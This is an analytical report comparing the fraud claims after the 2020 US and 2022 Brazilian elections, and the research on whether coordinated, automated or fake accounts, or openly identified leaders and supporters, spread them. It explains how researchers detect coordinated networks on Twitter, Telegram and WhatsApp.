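# Fake accounts, platform amplification and AI-generated content in the US election dispute of 2020–21 and the Brazilian one of 2022–23

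## The two disputes, and what counts as fake, automated or AI-generated

In November 2020 Donald Trump lost the US presidential election to Joe Biden, and in October 2022 Jair Bolsonaro lost the Brazilian one to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Trump and Bolsonaro were both sitting presidents who had told their supporters before the vote to expect fraud. In each country, those supporters spent about two months spreading claims of a stolen election online. A crowd then broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and another broke into government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023.

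### The two chronologies

| | US dispute | Brazilian dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 3 November 2020 | First round 2 October 2022, runoff 30 October |
| News of the winner | 7 November, from the Associated Press and the television networks | The same evening, from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections |
| First street action | 4 November, at vote-counting centres | Night of 30 October, on the highways |
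| Call to the capital | 19 December, a tweet by Trump | First week of January, in chat groups |
| Attack | 6 January 2021 | 8 January 2023 |
| New president takes office | 20 January 2021 | 1 January 2023 |

The events in the last two rows happened in opposite order in the two countries. Biden had not yet taken office when the crowd in Washington gathered, wanting to stop Congress from certifying his victory. Lula had been president for a week when the crowd reached Brasília, and Brazil's Congress was not in session. Many of the rioters in Brasília said they wanted the army to remove him.

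Roger Stone, a longtime associate of Trump, had already used the American slogan, "Stop the Steal", in 2016. Just Security's *#StopTheSteal*, a timeline by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, dates its return to 7 September 2020, eight weeks before election day. That day the far-right media personality Jack Posobiec tweeted that "Stop the Steal" was coming, and the activist Ali Alexander announced a database of Trump supporters whom he could send to counting places. Early on 4 November, while votes were still being counted, Trump declared victory and spoke of "a major fraud on our nation". The organisation Women for America First founded a Facebook group called STOP THE STEAL, which gained hundreds of thousands of members before Facebook shut it down on 5 November.

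The organisers carried on through their own websites and mailing lists, and thousands of people marched in Washington on 14 November and again on 12 December. A week after the second march, Trump announced a protest for 6 January and wrote, "Be there, will be wild!" Alexander's group promoted it on a site named WildProtest.com. By 4 January, users of the forum TheDonald.win were sharing a map that marked the access tunnels under the Capitol. On 6 January, Trump told a crowd near the White House that they would all walk to the Capitol. Five people died in the attack on the Capitol that day.

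Bolsonaro had attacked Brazil's electronic voting machines for years, and in July 2022 he called in foreign ambassadors to hear his case against the machines. He lost the runoff by less than two percentage points. By 1 November his supporters had set up at least 267 roadblocks, according to the Federal Highway Police. As the blockades weakened, supporters camped outside army bases and asked for a "military intervention", relying on a misreading of article 142 of the constitution, which describes the role of the armed forces. In early January, people in WhatsApp and Telegram groups invited one another to "Selma's party" in Brasília, a code name that plays on *selva*, a Brazilian army greeting. More than 100 buses arrived on 7 January. The next afternoon the crowd marched from the camp at army headquarters and broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and security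 forces needed more than five hours to clear the buildings. Bolsonaro, who had been in Florida since the last days of his term, had issued no public summons like Trump's.

### How courts and election bodies disposed of the claims

The American claims concerned ballots from dead or ineligible voters, irregular postal votes, observers shut out of counting rooms, and machines that switched votes. The states with close results had a paper record of each vote, so they could check the counts. Election officials said in a joint statement, published by the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) in November 2020, that there was no evidence that any voting system had lost or changed votes.

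*Lost, Not Stolen* (Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), the fullest review of the lawsuits, examined all 64 cases that Trump and his supporters brought in six contested states. Eight conservatives wrote it, most of them former judges, senators or lawyers with long ties to the Republican Party, and they had no partisan reason to find against Trump. Judges dismissed 20 of the cases before any hearing on the merits, the plaintiffs withdrew 14, and 30 were heard on the merits. Trump's side won one, in Pennsylvania, which involved far too few votes to change the result. Reviews outside the courts also went against Trump. Georgia recounted all five million of its ballots by hand. In Arizona, the state senate gave the ballots to Cyber Ninjas, a private firm that Trump's camp favoured, and the firm's count added 99 votes to Biden's total and took 261 from Trump's.

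Brazil could not settle the matter with a hand recount because its voting machines keep no paper record of individual votes. Each machine prints its totals when voting closes, and parties and citizens can compare these printouts with the published results. On 22 November 2022 Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the TSE to discard the runoff votes from older machine models, which made up more than half of all machines in use, because their log files lacked an individual serial number. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who then presided over the TSE, pointed out that the same machines had been used in the first round, when the party won more lower-house seats than any other, and told it to contest both rounds. The party declined. Moraes rejected the petition a day later for lack of any evidence and fined the party's coalition 22.9 million reais for litigating in bad faith. The Defence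 Ministry, whose technicians had inspected the system, reported no fraud but said it could not rule it out, which gave the people in the camps a reason to keep believing that fraud had occurred.

US courts convicted more than 1,200 people over the Capitol attack, according to ABC News' *Judge criticizes the Justice Department* (2026). After returning to office in January 2025, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people and commuted the sentences of 14 others, according to *Full list of January 6 prisoners released by Trump* (Rahman, 2025). That November he pardoned at least 77 allies over the effort to reverse the result, but the pardons were largely symbolic and left state charges standing. The last Capitol prosecution, against leaders of the Oath Keepers militia, ended in August 2026, when a judge reluctantly dismissed it at the government's request. The federal government has also pursued the fraud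 claim. In 2026 the FBI seized the 2020 ballots of Fulton County, Georgia, and *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election* (Groves, 2026) reported that 260 analysts were working through records checks.

In Brazil, the TSE barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 for abusing his power and casting unfounded doubt on the voting system. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years and three months for an attempted coup and four related crimes. It counted organised disinformation as part of the plot. He is serving the sentence at home because of poor health, and it may be shortened. By 6 December 2026, most of the court's justices had voted to uphold a law that changes how judges calculate such sentences, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026). More than 450 people jailed over the Brasília riots could also benefit, according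 to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026).

### Where the claims travelled

In the United States the claims spread mostly in public. Trump had more than 80 million followers on Twitter, and journalists reported what he wrote there. Facebook groups could grow to any size in days and had an events page for rallies. YouTube mattered more than most accounts of the dispute suggest. The Digital Forensic Research Lab counted over 70 million likes, shares and comments on links that mentioned "Stop the Steal" between September 2020 and early February 2021. More than 83 percent of these were for YouTube videos, though the count included critical news coverage as well as promotion. Parler, MeWe and TheDonald.win were much smaller. They attracted people whom the large platforms had removed or who expected to be removed, and the talk there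 was more violent.

Brazilians rely on WhatsApp for everyday messages much more than Americans do, partly because mobile carriers commonly don't count it toward data limits. WhatsApp groups held only a few hundred people in 2022, so people spread claims by forwarding them from group to group. Telegram allowed groups of up to 200,000 and broadcast channels of unlimited size, and it moderated little, so it was the natural choice for reaching large audiences. Politicians and journalists used Twitter much as they did in the United States. TikTok and Kwai, a Chinese-owned rival that paid users small sums to watch videos and invite friends, were newer. People downloaded short clips from both and sent them on through WhatsApp.

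Brazil's TSE, which has no American counterpart, both runs the vote and rules on campaign content. From 20 October 2022, it could give platforms two hours to remove a post it had found false.

Researchers could collect millions of public tweets, but WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so outsiders see only the groups they manage to join. The evidence is therefore thinner for WhatsApp, which carried much of the traffic in Brazil.

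### Coordinated, automated, fake, AI-generated

Commentary on both disputes uses "bots", "fake accounts" and "disinformation networks" almost as synonyms. These terms cover four separate properties, and an account or post can have any one without the others.

Accounts are coordinated when several of them act on a shared plan. If thirty members of a parish group in Ohio agree to post the same hashtag at eight in the evening, using their own names, typing their own posts and believing every word, their posts are coordinated but not fake, automated or AI-generated.

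An automated account, or bot, is one on which software does all or most of the posting by itself. A retired engineer in Curitiba might write a script that reposts every notice from the electoral court, and explain this in his profile under his real name. His account would be a bot, even though he works alone, misleads nobody and reposts only notices written by people.

A fake account misrepresents who runs it. For example, a man in Tampa might post as "Denise, poll worker, Detroit", with a photograph copied from a stranger's page. The account is fake even though he works alone and types every post himself.

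"AI-generated" describes text, pictures, sound or video that a machine-learning model produced. If a teacher in Recife asks an image generator for a burning ballot box and posts the result once under her own name, the image is AI-generated, but her account is authentic and she runs it alone and by hand.

Whether a claim is true is also a separate question. A voter in Phoenix who sincerely but wrongly writes that a machine switched her vote has spread a false claim, and none of the four words applies to her.

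Facebook's term *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, in use since 2018, combines two of the properties. It means groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. The parish group does not qualify because its members are open about their identity, and "Denise" does not because she is alone. Twenty accounts like "Denise" under one manager would qualify, whether or not they used software or posted accurate information, because the rule concerns conduct, not content. An announcement that Facebook has removed such a network therefore does not by itself show whether bots or AI were involved.

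The properties also differ in how hard they are to prove. Anyone with the data can look for coordination in the timing and repeated wording of posts, and for automation in their pace and regularity, though keen human users can produce similar patterns. Showing that an account is fake requires finding out who runs it, which usually only the platform or the police can do. Much of the confusion in the public debate comes from treating these patterns as proof that an account is fake.

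### What AI could do in 2020 and in 2022

A typical bot in 2020 reposted or pasted what a person had written, which takes a few lines of ordinary code and no AI. AI could already supply the profile picture, however. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, until the second does little better than chance. From 2019, a public website showed a new portrait of a nonexistent person each time the page was reloaded. These GAN faces suited fake accounts well because a reverse image search finds no original, although the eyes tended to be in the same position in every picture.

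Text generators were still at an early stage during the US dispute. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full in late 2019, and anyone could run it, but its paragraphs soon lost coherence. GPT-3, which followed in June 2020, wrote far better, but OpenAI gave access only to users from a waiting list. Deepfakes, meaning audio or video in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, took skill and plenty of footage of the target. The public had no good tool for turning a written description into a picture. OpenAI announced its first, DALL-E, on 5 January 2021, the day before the Capitol attack, but kept it in-house.

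Two years later, anyone could use much of this technology. OpenAI had dropped the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021, so a Brazilian campaigner could have paid to generate passable Portuguese posts in bulk. The image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 opened to the public between July and September 2022, shortly before the first round of the election. Software could also imitate a voice from recordings and adjust a speaker's lips to match new audio, so a forger could change one sentence in a genuine broadcast. Altered newscasts of this kind circulated during the campaign.

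ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month after the runoff and 39 days before the attack in Brasília, so it could not have affected the vote or contributed to the first wave of fraud claims. At most, it could have been used during the last weeks of the camps.

### Three explanations

One explanation for how the claims spread so far is that a small number of operators used coordinated and automated accounts to make a fringe belief look like common opinion. On this view, they used scripts, false personas or the same text pasted many times, and real users adopted the belief because everyone else seemed to hold it.

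Others reply that the claims did not need such help to spread. Presidents, members of Congress and influencers with huge followings made them under their own names. Ordinary supporters sent in supposed evidence from their polling places, which the leaders repeated to a wider audience. Researchers call this joint production *participatory disinformation*, and most of the people involved are who they say they are.

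A third answer emphasizes the platforms' role. No matter who wrote the claims, group invitations, recommendations and search results showed them to people who had not looked for them.

All three explanations could be partly right, but they imply different outcomes if the platforms had deleted every bot and fake account on the eve of each vote. If the operators of those accounts were inflating the claims, most of the apparent support would have vanished. If leaders and sincere supporters were spreading them, little would have changed. If the platforms' own features were spreading them, limiting how fast a new group could grow would have mattered more than the deletions.

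## The view that coordinated and automated accounts inflated the fraud claims

People who cannot check a claim themselves often judge it by how many others seem to accept it. On Twitter, they could always see the repost count and replies under a tweet and the list of trending topics. A few hundred accounts can make a claim look more popular on all three measures by reposting the same politician within seconds or pasting one sentence into thousands of conversations.

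Researchers who think coordinated and automated accounts inflated the fraud claims in the two disputes speak of manufactured consensus. They claim that organised accounts produced a large volume of activity at the right moments, which sincere users and journalists mistook for public opinion. This claim does not require that any of the believers were fake. In *The Role of WhatsApp and Telegram on the Attacks Against Electoral Integrity*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Regattieri and Salles (2024) see "orchestrated coordination" by Bolsonaro's movement in Brazil.

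Outsiders can rarely find out who runs an account, so the evidence for this view is mostly statistical. It consists of behaviour that unconnected people would be unlikely to produce by chance.

### How researchers look for coordination

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for detecting coordinated accounts. It assumes that authentic users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence counts as evidence of coordination. The researcher first guesses which behavior might reveal coordination, such as posting the same pictures or using the same hashtags in the same order, and records which accounts left which traces. She then builds a network linking accounts that share traces, with stronger links between accounts that share more. Popular items count for less, because independent users often mention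 the same celebrity. Finally, she deletes the weaker links, in some cases all but the strongest half of one percent, and looks for groups of accounts that are still connected.

Researchers have to judge how similar accounts' behaviour must be to count as coordinated. A strict threshold misses some coordinated accounts, and a loose one includes people who merely have the same tastes. Pacheco and colleagues set a strict threshold and advise checking the resulting clusters by hand, since the method reveals neither the intent behind the coordination nor whether software did the posting. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) reports that, even in that quieter contest, every online community examined showed some coordination, and the most tightly coordinated communities were small groups of activists, not supporters of the main parties. Some coordination among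 people who deny an election result is therefore unsurprising, so the important questions are how much there was and what it amplified.

Two versions of the method matter most for the US dispute. One is the rapid-retweet network, which identifies accounts that boost a chosen speaker. When an account retweets a post within a set time, such as 60 seconds, the researchers draw an arrow from that account to the tweet's author. They drop any pair of accounts where this happened only once, since anyone might happen to see a tweet as it arrives. They also ignore quote tweets, because people often quote a post to attack it. Where many accounts keep boosting the same speaker, the arrows form a star with the speaker in the middle. A person needs time to notice and read a tweet before reposting it, so repeatedly doing so within seconds suggests a script or an arrangement, though a very devoted follower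 with notifications switched on could also do it.

The other version looks for copypasta, the same text posted many times as if each author had thought of it alone. Here the researchers leave retweets out, because a retweet is identical to its original by design. Comparing every tweet with every other is hopeless at scale (a million tweets make half a trillion pairs), so they sort the tweets by time and compare each one only with its neighbours in a sliding window of ten. A standard text-matching procedure, the Ratcliff/Obershelp algorithm, finds the longest run of characters that both texts contain, then the longest run in what remains on either side, and so on until nothing matches. The similarity score is

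2 × (number of matching characters) ÷ (total characters in both texts),

which gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. "Stop the steal now" has 18 characters and "Stop the steal today" has 20. They match on 16, so the score is 32/38, or 0.84. The researchers then join all pairs above a chosen threshold, and each cluster that results is a family of near-copies.

Near-identical tweets from many accounts did appear after the American vote. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) opens with a data scientist who noticed a tweet by someone who said they were divorcing their partner for voting for Biden and moving immediately to Pakistan. Dozens of other accounts told the same story with a different destination. None of the accounts was automated. The tweets may have been part of a campaign to persuade Americans that their society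 could not accept an election result, or a joke that people copied for fun.

### Twitter before the Capitol attack

*Tracking Fringe and Coordinated Activity on Twitter* (Vishnuprasad, Nogara and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough use of both techniques on the US dispute. It covers about 568 million tweets from July 2020 to January 2021, drawn from a public collection of election tweets, and follows 19 hashtags that earlier researchers had linked to conspiracy theories. Some concerned the vote itself, such as #stopthesteal, #dominion (after a maker of voting machines) and #sharpiegate (after the felt-tip pens that had supposedly spoiled ballots in conservative precincts). Others came from QAnon, a movement whose followers believe that a secret ring of Satanic child abusers conspired against Trump, and one concerned the pandemic.

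With a 60-second window, the rapid-retweet network consisted largely of star-shaped clusters centred on well-known people and outlets, some with millions of followers. They included the Republican politicians Kelli Ward and Ed Martin, the pro-Trump broadcaster RSB Network, Tom Fitton of the activist group Judicial Watch, and the television host Lou Dobbs. When Vishnuprasad and colleagues halved the window to 30 seconds, the network became sparser but kept its basic structure, with many of the same names at the centres. They interpreted this as a sustained effort to amplify particular speakers. The rapid retweeters spread the hashtag #stopthesteal most, at 43 percent, followed by #dobbs at 31 percent.

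To classify these accounts, the team used labels from an earlier project that had sorted Twitter users into promoters and detractors of the fraud claims, based on the links, images and videos they shared. In the rapid-retweet network, 83 percent were promoters, only slightly more than the 81.5 percent among all labelled users in the data.

The copypasta results are stronger. Vishnuprasad and colleagues found that the similarity scores had two peaks, one for pairs of unrelated tweets and one for near-copies, and they set the threshold at 0.7, in the gap between them. They then ran the same comparison on a random sample of election tweets that carried none of the 19 hashtags and found less copying than in the fringe tweets. Of the copied tweets, 76 percent carried #stopthesteal. About 95 percent of the users who posted copied tweets were promoters, well above the promoters' share of the data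 as a whole.

Human annotators on another project had already catalogued tweets by the misleading story they told, and about 60 percent of the copypasta clusters contained at least one of these tweets. Stop the Steal accounted for 83 percent of the catalogued tweets in these clusters but only about half in the data as a whole, where most of the rest were about Dominion. People were copying the stolen-election slogan far more than its overall popularity would explain.

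Much of the copied text told readers to march, sign petitions, give money, contact elected Republicans, or join a "tweet-storm", in which supporters post together at an agreed time. Accounts mostly posted the copies as quotes of and replies to other users' tweets, where new audiences would come across them, and rarely as new posts. Vishnuprasad and colleagues suspect that software did some of this but did not test the idea.

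Only 48 accounts took part in both the rapid retweeting and the copying. Those who believe the amplification was organised can interpret this as a division of labour, with one set of accounts promoting the leaders and another repeating slogans. The small overlap also makes it unlikely that a single operation ran both activities.

The paper also treats the coordination as inauthentic and malicious because the hashtags stood for theories already proved false. This inference is weak, since people who sincerely believe a false theory use its hashtags too. The team acknowledges that it could recover only 52 percent of the original collection, mainly because Twitter had since removed posts and accounts, and that it did not study bots, state-run accounts or other platforms. It therefore regards its figures as a lower bound.

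Dilley, Welna and Foster (2022) found similar patterns over the same months in *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare*, which covers five studies of accounts that promoted QAnon between August 2020 and January 2021. They report large-scale coordination, which they call astroturfing, meaning an organised campaign that passes itself off as a grassroots movement. But they chose accounts partly because they already knew or suspected that the owners were promoting propaganda. Their result is therefore much better evidence of how the promoters worked together than of how much of the QAnon conversation they produced.

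*Coordinating Narratives and the Capitol Riots on Parler* (2021) used text similarity to map clusters of users who posted very similar messages on Parler, a smaller platform. Nearly all the conversation concerned the election. One cluster of QAnon believers shared reports that protesters had reached Nancy Pelosi's office and pleaded with others to spread the news. Another cluster, of users with a military identity, repeated calls to "stop the steal".

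### Shared names, bot scores and creation dates

Three other methods look at the accounts themselves. They matter more for Brazil, though Pacheco and colleagues first tried the simplest one on a general sample of Twitter.

Every Twitter account had a permanent number and a handle, the name after the @ sign, which its owner could change. Once an owner gave up a handle, somebody else could take it. Researchers can use the permanent numbers to trace which accounts have used the same handle and link them. A group rotating handles is hard to explain as coincidence. In 54 million records from a bot-checking service, Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 accounts that had shared handles. In one case, 23 accounts took the same handle within five days in March 2017. The handle belonged to a persona that had made the news for an offensive tweet about Barack Obama, and the researchers guess that someone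 wanted to keep the persona active in case Twitter suspended it. Six other accounts traded handles that were pro-Trump one month and anti-Trump another, apparently to collect donations from both camps.

Bot scores come from a classifier, a program trained on accounts that people have labelled as human or automated. It scores a new account from 0 to 1 by comparing features such as follower count, posting rate and the look of the user name with those of the labelled accounts. A score of 0.8 means that the account closely resembles known bots, not that there is an 80 percent chance that software runs it. The best-known classifier, Botometer, came from Indiana University. Its lighter version needs only the profile information attached to a single tweet, so a researcher can score hundreds of millions of tweets with few resources.

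High bot scores and membership in a coordinated group often don't coincide. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their five test cases, and in two of those most of the coordinated accounts scored low, like ordinary people. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026), which examined tweets about COVID-19, found no significant difference in bot scores between coordinated accounts and others. Many of the highest-scoring accounts in that study were open about being bots and posted links to new scientific papers. The study used archived scores because Botometer stopped operating at the end of May 2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data, so nobody can now rerun the tool on the accounts from either dispute.

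The crudest way to look for fake accounts is to compare their creation dates. People who set up accounts in bulk tend to do it in one sitting, so researchers count how many accounts in a conversation were created on the same day, or within the same few seconds, and look for spikes.

For the United States, the evidence on bots and new accounts is thin. *The Big Lie*, written by Conti, Vij and colleagues for a student laboratory at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, uses counts from Bot Sentinel, a service that tracks suspicious Twitter accounts. Between six and seven in the morning on 4 November 2020, #StopTheSteal was the fourth most common hashtag among the accounts that the service had flagged. It was in their top ten on each day of the week before the Capitol attack, and on 6 January it appeared in a tenth of all their tweets that carried hashtags. This evidence is weaker than that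 of the network studies, because *The Big Lie* treats "fake accounts" and "bots" as synonyms and does not give the share of the hashtag's total traffic that came from such accounts, which is needed to show that bots inflated it. It also reports that real accounts, including the Philadelphia Republican Party's, had used the hashtag thousands of times before the flagged ones picked it up, so by its account bots amplified a slogan that others had launched.

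New accounts seem to have contributed little to the QAnon part of the conversation. In July 2020 Twitter judged some QAnon activity to be manipulation and removed more than 7,000 accounts for spam, evading earlier bans and running several accounts at once. *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021) examined whether new accounts replaced them. Tweets with QAnon keywords fell sharply, but QAnon accounts kept tweeting about as much as before, and those created after the purge produced less than 3 percent of the total.

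### Bot scores in Brazilian politics, 2018 to 2023

The Brazilian data cover a longer period than the American data. For *Bots, Elections, and Controversies*, Pacheco (2023) collected tweets about the electoral court and the presidential candidates of 2018 and 2022, using the candidates' names, campaign hashtags and official accounts. He gathered 437 million tweets from 13 million accounts between August 2018 and March 2023, when Twitter closed the data stream. He changed his search terms only once, when the court published the list of candidates for 2022, so a rise in the figures is unlikely to come from a change in what he collected.

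Pacheco calculated the daily share of active accounts with a bot score above 0.5. It mostly stayed between 15 and 20 percent, but it spiked after the 2022 election and on certain days exceeded half. (A 2017 estimate put social bots at 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts generally.) Pacheco also averaged the scores across each day's tweets, so an account that posted fifty times counted fifty times. This average rose over the whole period, with a jump when the pandemic began and its highest peaks in the days after the election. If the share of bot-like accounts stays level while the average score rises, those accounts must be posting more.

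The timing is central to the argument that the fraud claims were inflated, because they needed to look popular in exactly those days, when supporters were deciding whether to join the roadblocks and the camps. Days with higher average scores also had a larger share of replies (a correlation of 0.66) and a smaller share of retweets. That pattern would fit accounts that push into other people's conversations.

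Other oddities in the data suggest organised activity over the whole five years. Some accounts went through more than a hundred handles, and Pacheco mapped large groups of accounts that shared names. A few accounts posted close to 100,000 tweets each. When he sorted the 13 million accounts by creation date, he found days when far more were created than usual. Most of these days were in 2020, but the highest peak, over 20,000 accounts, was in 2022. He also found 41 accounts supposedly created on 1 January 1970, decades before Twitter existed. He calls these suspicious but allows that they may be a glitch. A glitch seems more likely, since many computer systems count time from that date and show it when the real one is missing.

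Pacheco's findings are limited evidence about the fraud claims because he measured discussion of Brazilian politics in general. The tweets he studied came from supporters of both Lula and Bolsonaro, and either side or both could have produced the post-election peaks. He also notes that his classifier was trained on data up to 2020 and may have misjudged newer accounts, and that he did not examine what the coordinated groups were campaigning for or whether they changed the wider conversation.

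For *Using the SP!CE Framework to Code Influence Campaign Activity on Social Media* (2023), Gocso, Perez Brito and colleagues checked accounts before Brazil's 2022 vote using bot-detection tools and creation dates. They assumed that accounts that looked automated and dated from between January and October 2022 had been made for the election. Because they picked their 450 items by hand, their results can't show how common such accounts were, but they do include an example of false popularity. An unofficial Twitter poll with 1,813 votes gave Bolsonaro 86.4 percent. People who saw such numbers and then heard that he had lost with 49.1 percent had some reason to feel cheated.

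### #BrazilWasStolen

On 4 November 2022, five days after the runoff, the English hashtag #BrazilWasStolen brought the fraud claim to the top of Twitter. Esteban Ponce de León's *Election fraud narratives surge on Brazilian Twitter following Bolsonaro defeat*, published by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, analysed the hashtag within two weeks. It began to trend at around six in the evening, roughly an hour after the Argentine marketer Fernando Cerimedo had gone live on YouTube with claims about the ballot boxes. The hashtag collected nearly 750,000 mentions that day, at times more than fifty a second, and had passed 1.5 million by 9 November. Somebody registered a website under the same name on 4 November.

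The busiest tenth of the accounts produced almost 60 percent of the traffic. Some of them posted the hashtag more than 300 times in one day, mostly by retweeting. In every measurement DFRLab took between six and midnight, the busiest tenth accounted for more than 45 percent. The number of people involved was therefore far below the three-quarters of a million that someone reading the trending list might have assumed. This is the best single piece of evidence from Brazil that a minority inflated the claims, and it holds whether the busiest accounts belonged to scripts, paid staff or retired people. However, such concentration is common online. Pacheco found that a small minority of accounts wrote a disproportionate share of Brazilian political tweets in general, so the concentration alone is not evidence of a plot.

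DFRLab also cites timing as a sign of coordination. Most tweets by the thousand most active accounts came within three to five seconds of each other. If this refers to the gap between posts by different accounts, it is weak evidence, because the hashtag could appear fifty times in a second that day. If it means that each account was posting every few seconds, the accounts were probably automated.

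The other sign is the timing of new accounts. About 10 percent of the accounts that used the hashtag were created after the runoff. Of these, around 25 percent were created within five seconds of one another and 88 percent within a minute. How strongly this suggests coordination depends on how many new accounts there were, which DFRLab does not report. If 15,000 people had independently opened accounts at random moments over five days, nearly nine in ten of those accounts would have been followed by another within a minute, and about one in six within five seconds. The observed figures are not far from that.

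The argument that accounts inflated the fraud claims in Brazil depends much more on hyperactive older accounts than on new ones. New accounts wrote nearly 5 percent of the tweets that carried the hashtag on 4 November. Even if one operator had created all of them, the hashtag would still have had more than 700,000 mentions without them. DFRLab also acknowledges that some may have belonged to new users who joined because of the election.

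### Telegram and WhatsApp before 8 January

The calls to go to Brasília spread through chat groups rather than Twitter, where Brazilians argued in public. Researchers have also looked for organised posting in the public chat groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join.

On Telegram, Venâncio, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *Evidências de disseminação de conteúdo no Telegram*, collected more than half a million messages from 274 political groups between 1 and 15 January 2023. After removing greetings and other very short texts, they joined any two users who had posted the same message. That gave a network of 4,692 people, most of whom had probably just passed on something popular. To separate these from users with an unusually close tie, the team applied a disparity filter, which asks whether two users share more messages than chance would give them. If a user has *k* ties and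 shares *s* messages over all of them, the probability that a single tie would reach a weight of *w* by chance is

(1 − *w*/*s*)^(*k* − 1).

For a user with 11 ties and 40 shared messages, a tie of 12 messages has a probability of 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.03. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the tie counts as unusually strong. A tie of four messages has a probability of about 0.35, so the filter removes it.

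After this pruning, 316 users remained. They made up 6.7 percent of the network but had posted 28 percent of its messages and received 48 percent of its views. They posted directly in 132 of the network's 193 groups. A still stricter filter left 64 users, whose messages had over a fifth of the network's views. (Telegram warns that its view counter may count the same person more than once.) The messages in circulation were very explicit. One said that the people should invade Congress during the January recess, when nobody would be there, and another offered 3,000 buses to Brasília.

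Among messages that more than one user posted, those from a few hundred people drew nearly half of the views in the fortnight around the attack. This is the evidence of organised amplification most closely tied to the attack itself, and there is no comparable finding for so small a group in the US dispute. However, the filter detects persistent joint posting and cannot distinguish a paid operator from a dedicated volunteer who belongs to twenty groups. Half of the fortnight also came after the attack, when messages peaked. Venâncio and colleagues present the work as an initial analysis and have yet to study shared links and hashtags. *Unraveling User Coordination on Telegram* (Venâncio, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024), a companion study that covers the months before, analysed 620,000 messages from 256 groups around both rounds of voting and the riots. It again found a core of users who relayed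 the dominant topics to everyone else. Venâncio, Ferreira and colleagues say that these users "may be orchestrating" the distribution, and such data can hardly support a stronger claim.

WhatsApp is harder to study, and the results there are more mixed. Ozawa, Lukito and colleagues (2024), in *Brazilian Capitol attack*, used a company's monitoring data from more than 15,000 public groups, by far the largest sample. They counted messages containing *patriotas* ("patriots"), as Bolsonaro's supporters called themselves, from September 2022 to January 2023, and compared the daily numbers with 1.4 million tweets under the hashtag #patriotas. Volume on both platforms peaked just after the main events: Lula's victory, a first riot in Brasília on 12 December, and the attack of 8 January. They then ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict the next values of another.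 Rises on Twitter predicted rises on WhatsApp two to four days later, but not the reverse.

Ozawa and colleagues infer that Bolsonaro's supporters first published their propaganda on Twitter, to create the impression of agreement on a coup, and that ordinary users then spread it "organically" on WhatsApp. So even researchers who speak of manufactured consensus give real people the larger role in the second stage. Their test cannot confirm the first stage, because users on both platforms may have been reacting to the same news, with Twitter users reacting sooner. They themselves warn against drawing firm conclusions about cause.

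In the most direct search for coordination on WhatsApp, *From Fake News to Real Protests* (2025), Kansaon, Melo and colleagues examined 13 million messages from 1,444 political groups between July 2022 and January 2023. They found coordinated accounts active mainly in spreading news links, 26 percent of which led to misinformation sites. Such accounts also helped to organise protests and attacks over the election result. According to an online research summary of the paper, the team adapted the rapid-retweet network by linking users who had posted identical content within 60 seconds of each other at least five times. This left 1,575 accounts in 450 clusters. Nearly three-quarters of the clusters were pairs, but one had 332 members.

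According to the same summary, the coordinated accounts sent 59 percent of their messages directly instead of forwarding them. WhatsApp's main defence against mass messaging is a limit on forwarding, so the limit did not affect most of these messages. One message revealed the New York hotel where Supreme Court justices were staying in November 2022. It reached 102 groups, and people harassed the justices in person. Another presented a post-election speech by Bolsonaro as approval of military intervention, and reached 74 groups as the camps outside the barracks were forming. The coordinated accounts sent a little over 14,000 messages in total, according to the summary, or about one in every thousand the researchers collected. That was too few to make the groups look much busier than they were, so any influence the accounts had came from placing particular messages in many groups at the right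 time.

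## The view that politicians, influencers and real supporters spread the claims

In the rapid-retweet networks of the US dispute, the central accounts belonged to party officials, broadcasters and activists who posted under their own names. Researchers who think that identifiable people spread the fraud claims openly consider this the main finding. Trump had little need of bots because he could reach his own vast following with a claim in seconds. He also did not have to invent evidence, because his supporters sent it in.

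Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, is the researcher most closely associated with this view. *Anatomy of the Big Lie* (Hendrix, 2021) reports a talk in which she described the dispute as participatory disinformation. Disinformation here means false or misleading material spread on purpose, often for political gain, although many of the ordinary people who help produce it sincerely believe it.

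### How the cycle works

The cycle starts with a prediction of fraud. After his 2016 victory, Trump claimed that millions of people had voted illegally, and in 2020 he said for months that the election would be rigged. A supporter who believes this arrives at the polling place expecting fraud and may mistake an ordinary problem for it. From at least March 2020, the campaign also financed the "Army for Trump", whose volunteers watched polling places and drop boxes and collected evidence with their phones.

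Much of the evidence offered for fraud was honest error. The most detailed record of these errors is the Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021). The Partnership was a coalition of research groups at Stanford and the University of Washington, the Digital Forensic Research Lab and the analytics firm Graphika. Republicans in Congress later attacked its work as censorship. *The Long Fuse* describes a man who mistook ballot material from 2018, found in a dumpster, for proof of fraud in 2020. Another person filmed what looked like a poll worker moving ballots illegally, but it was a photographer moving his equipment.

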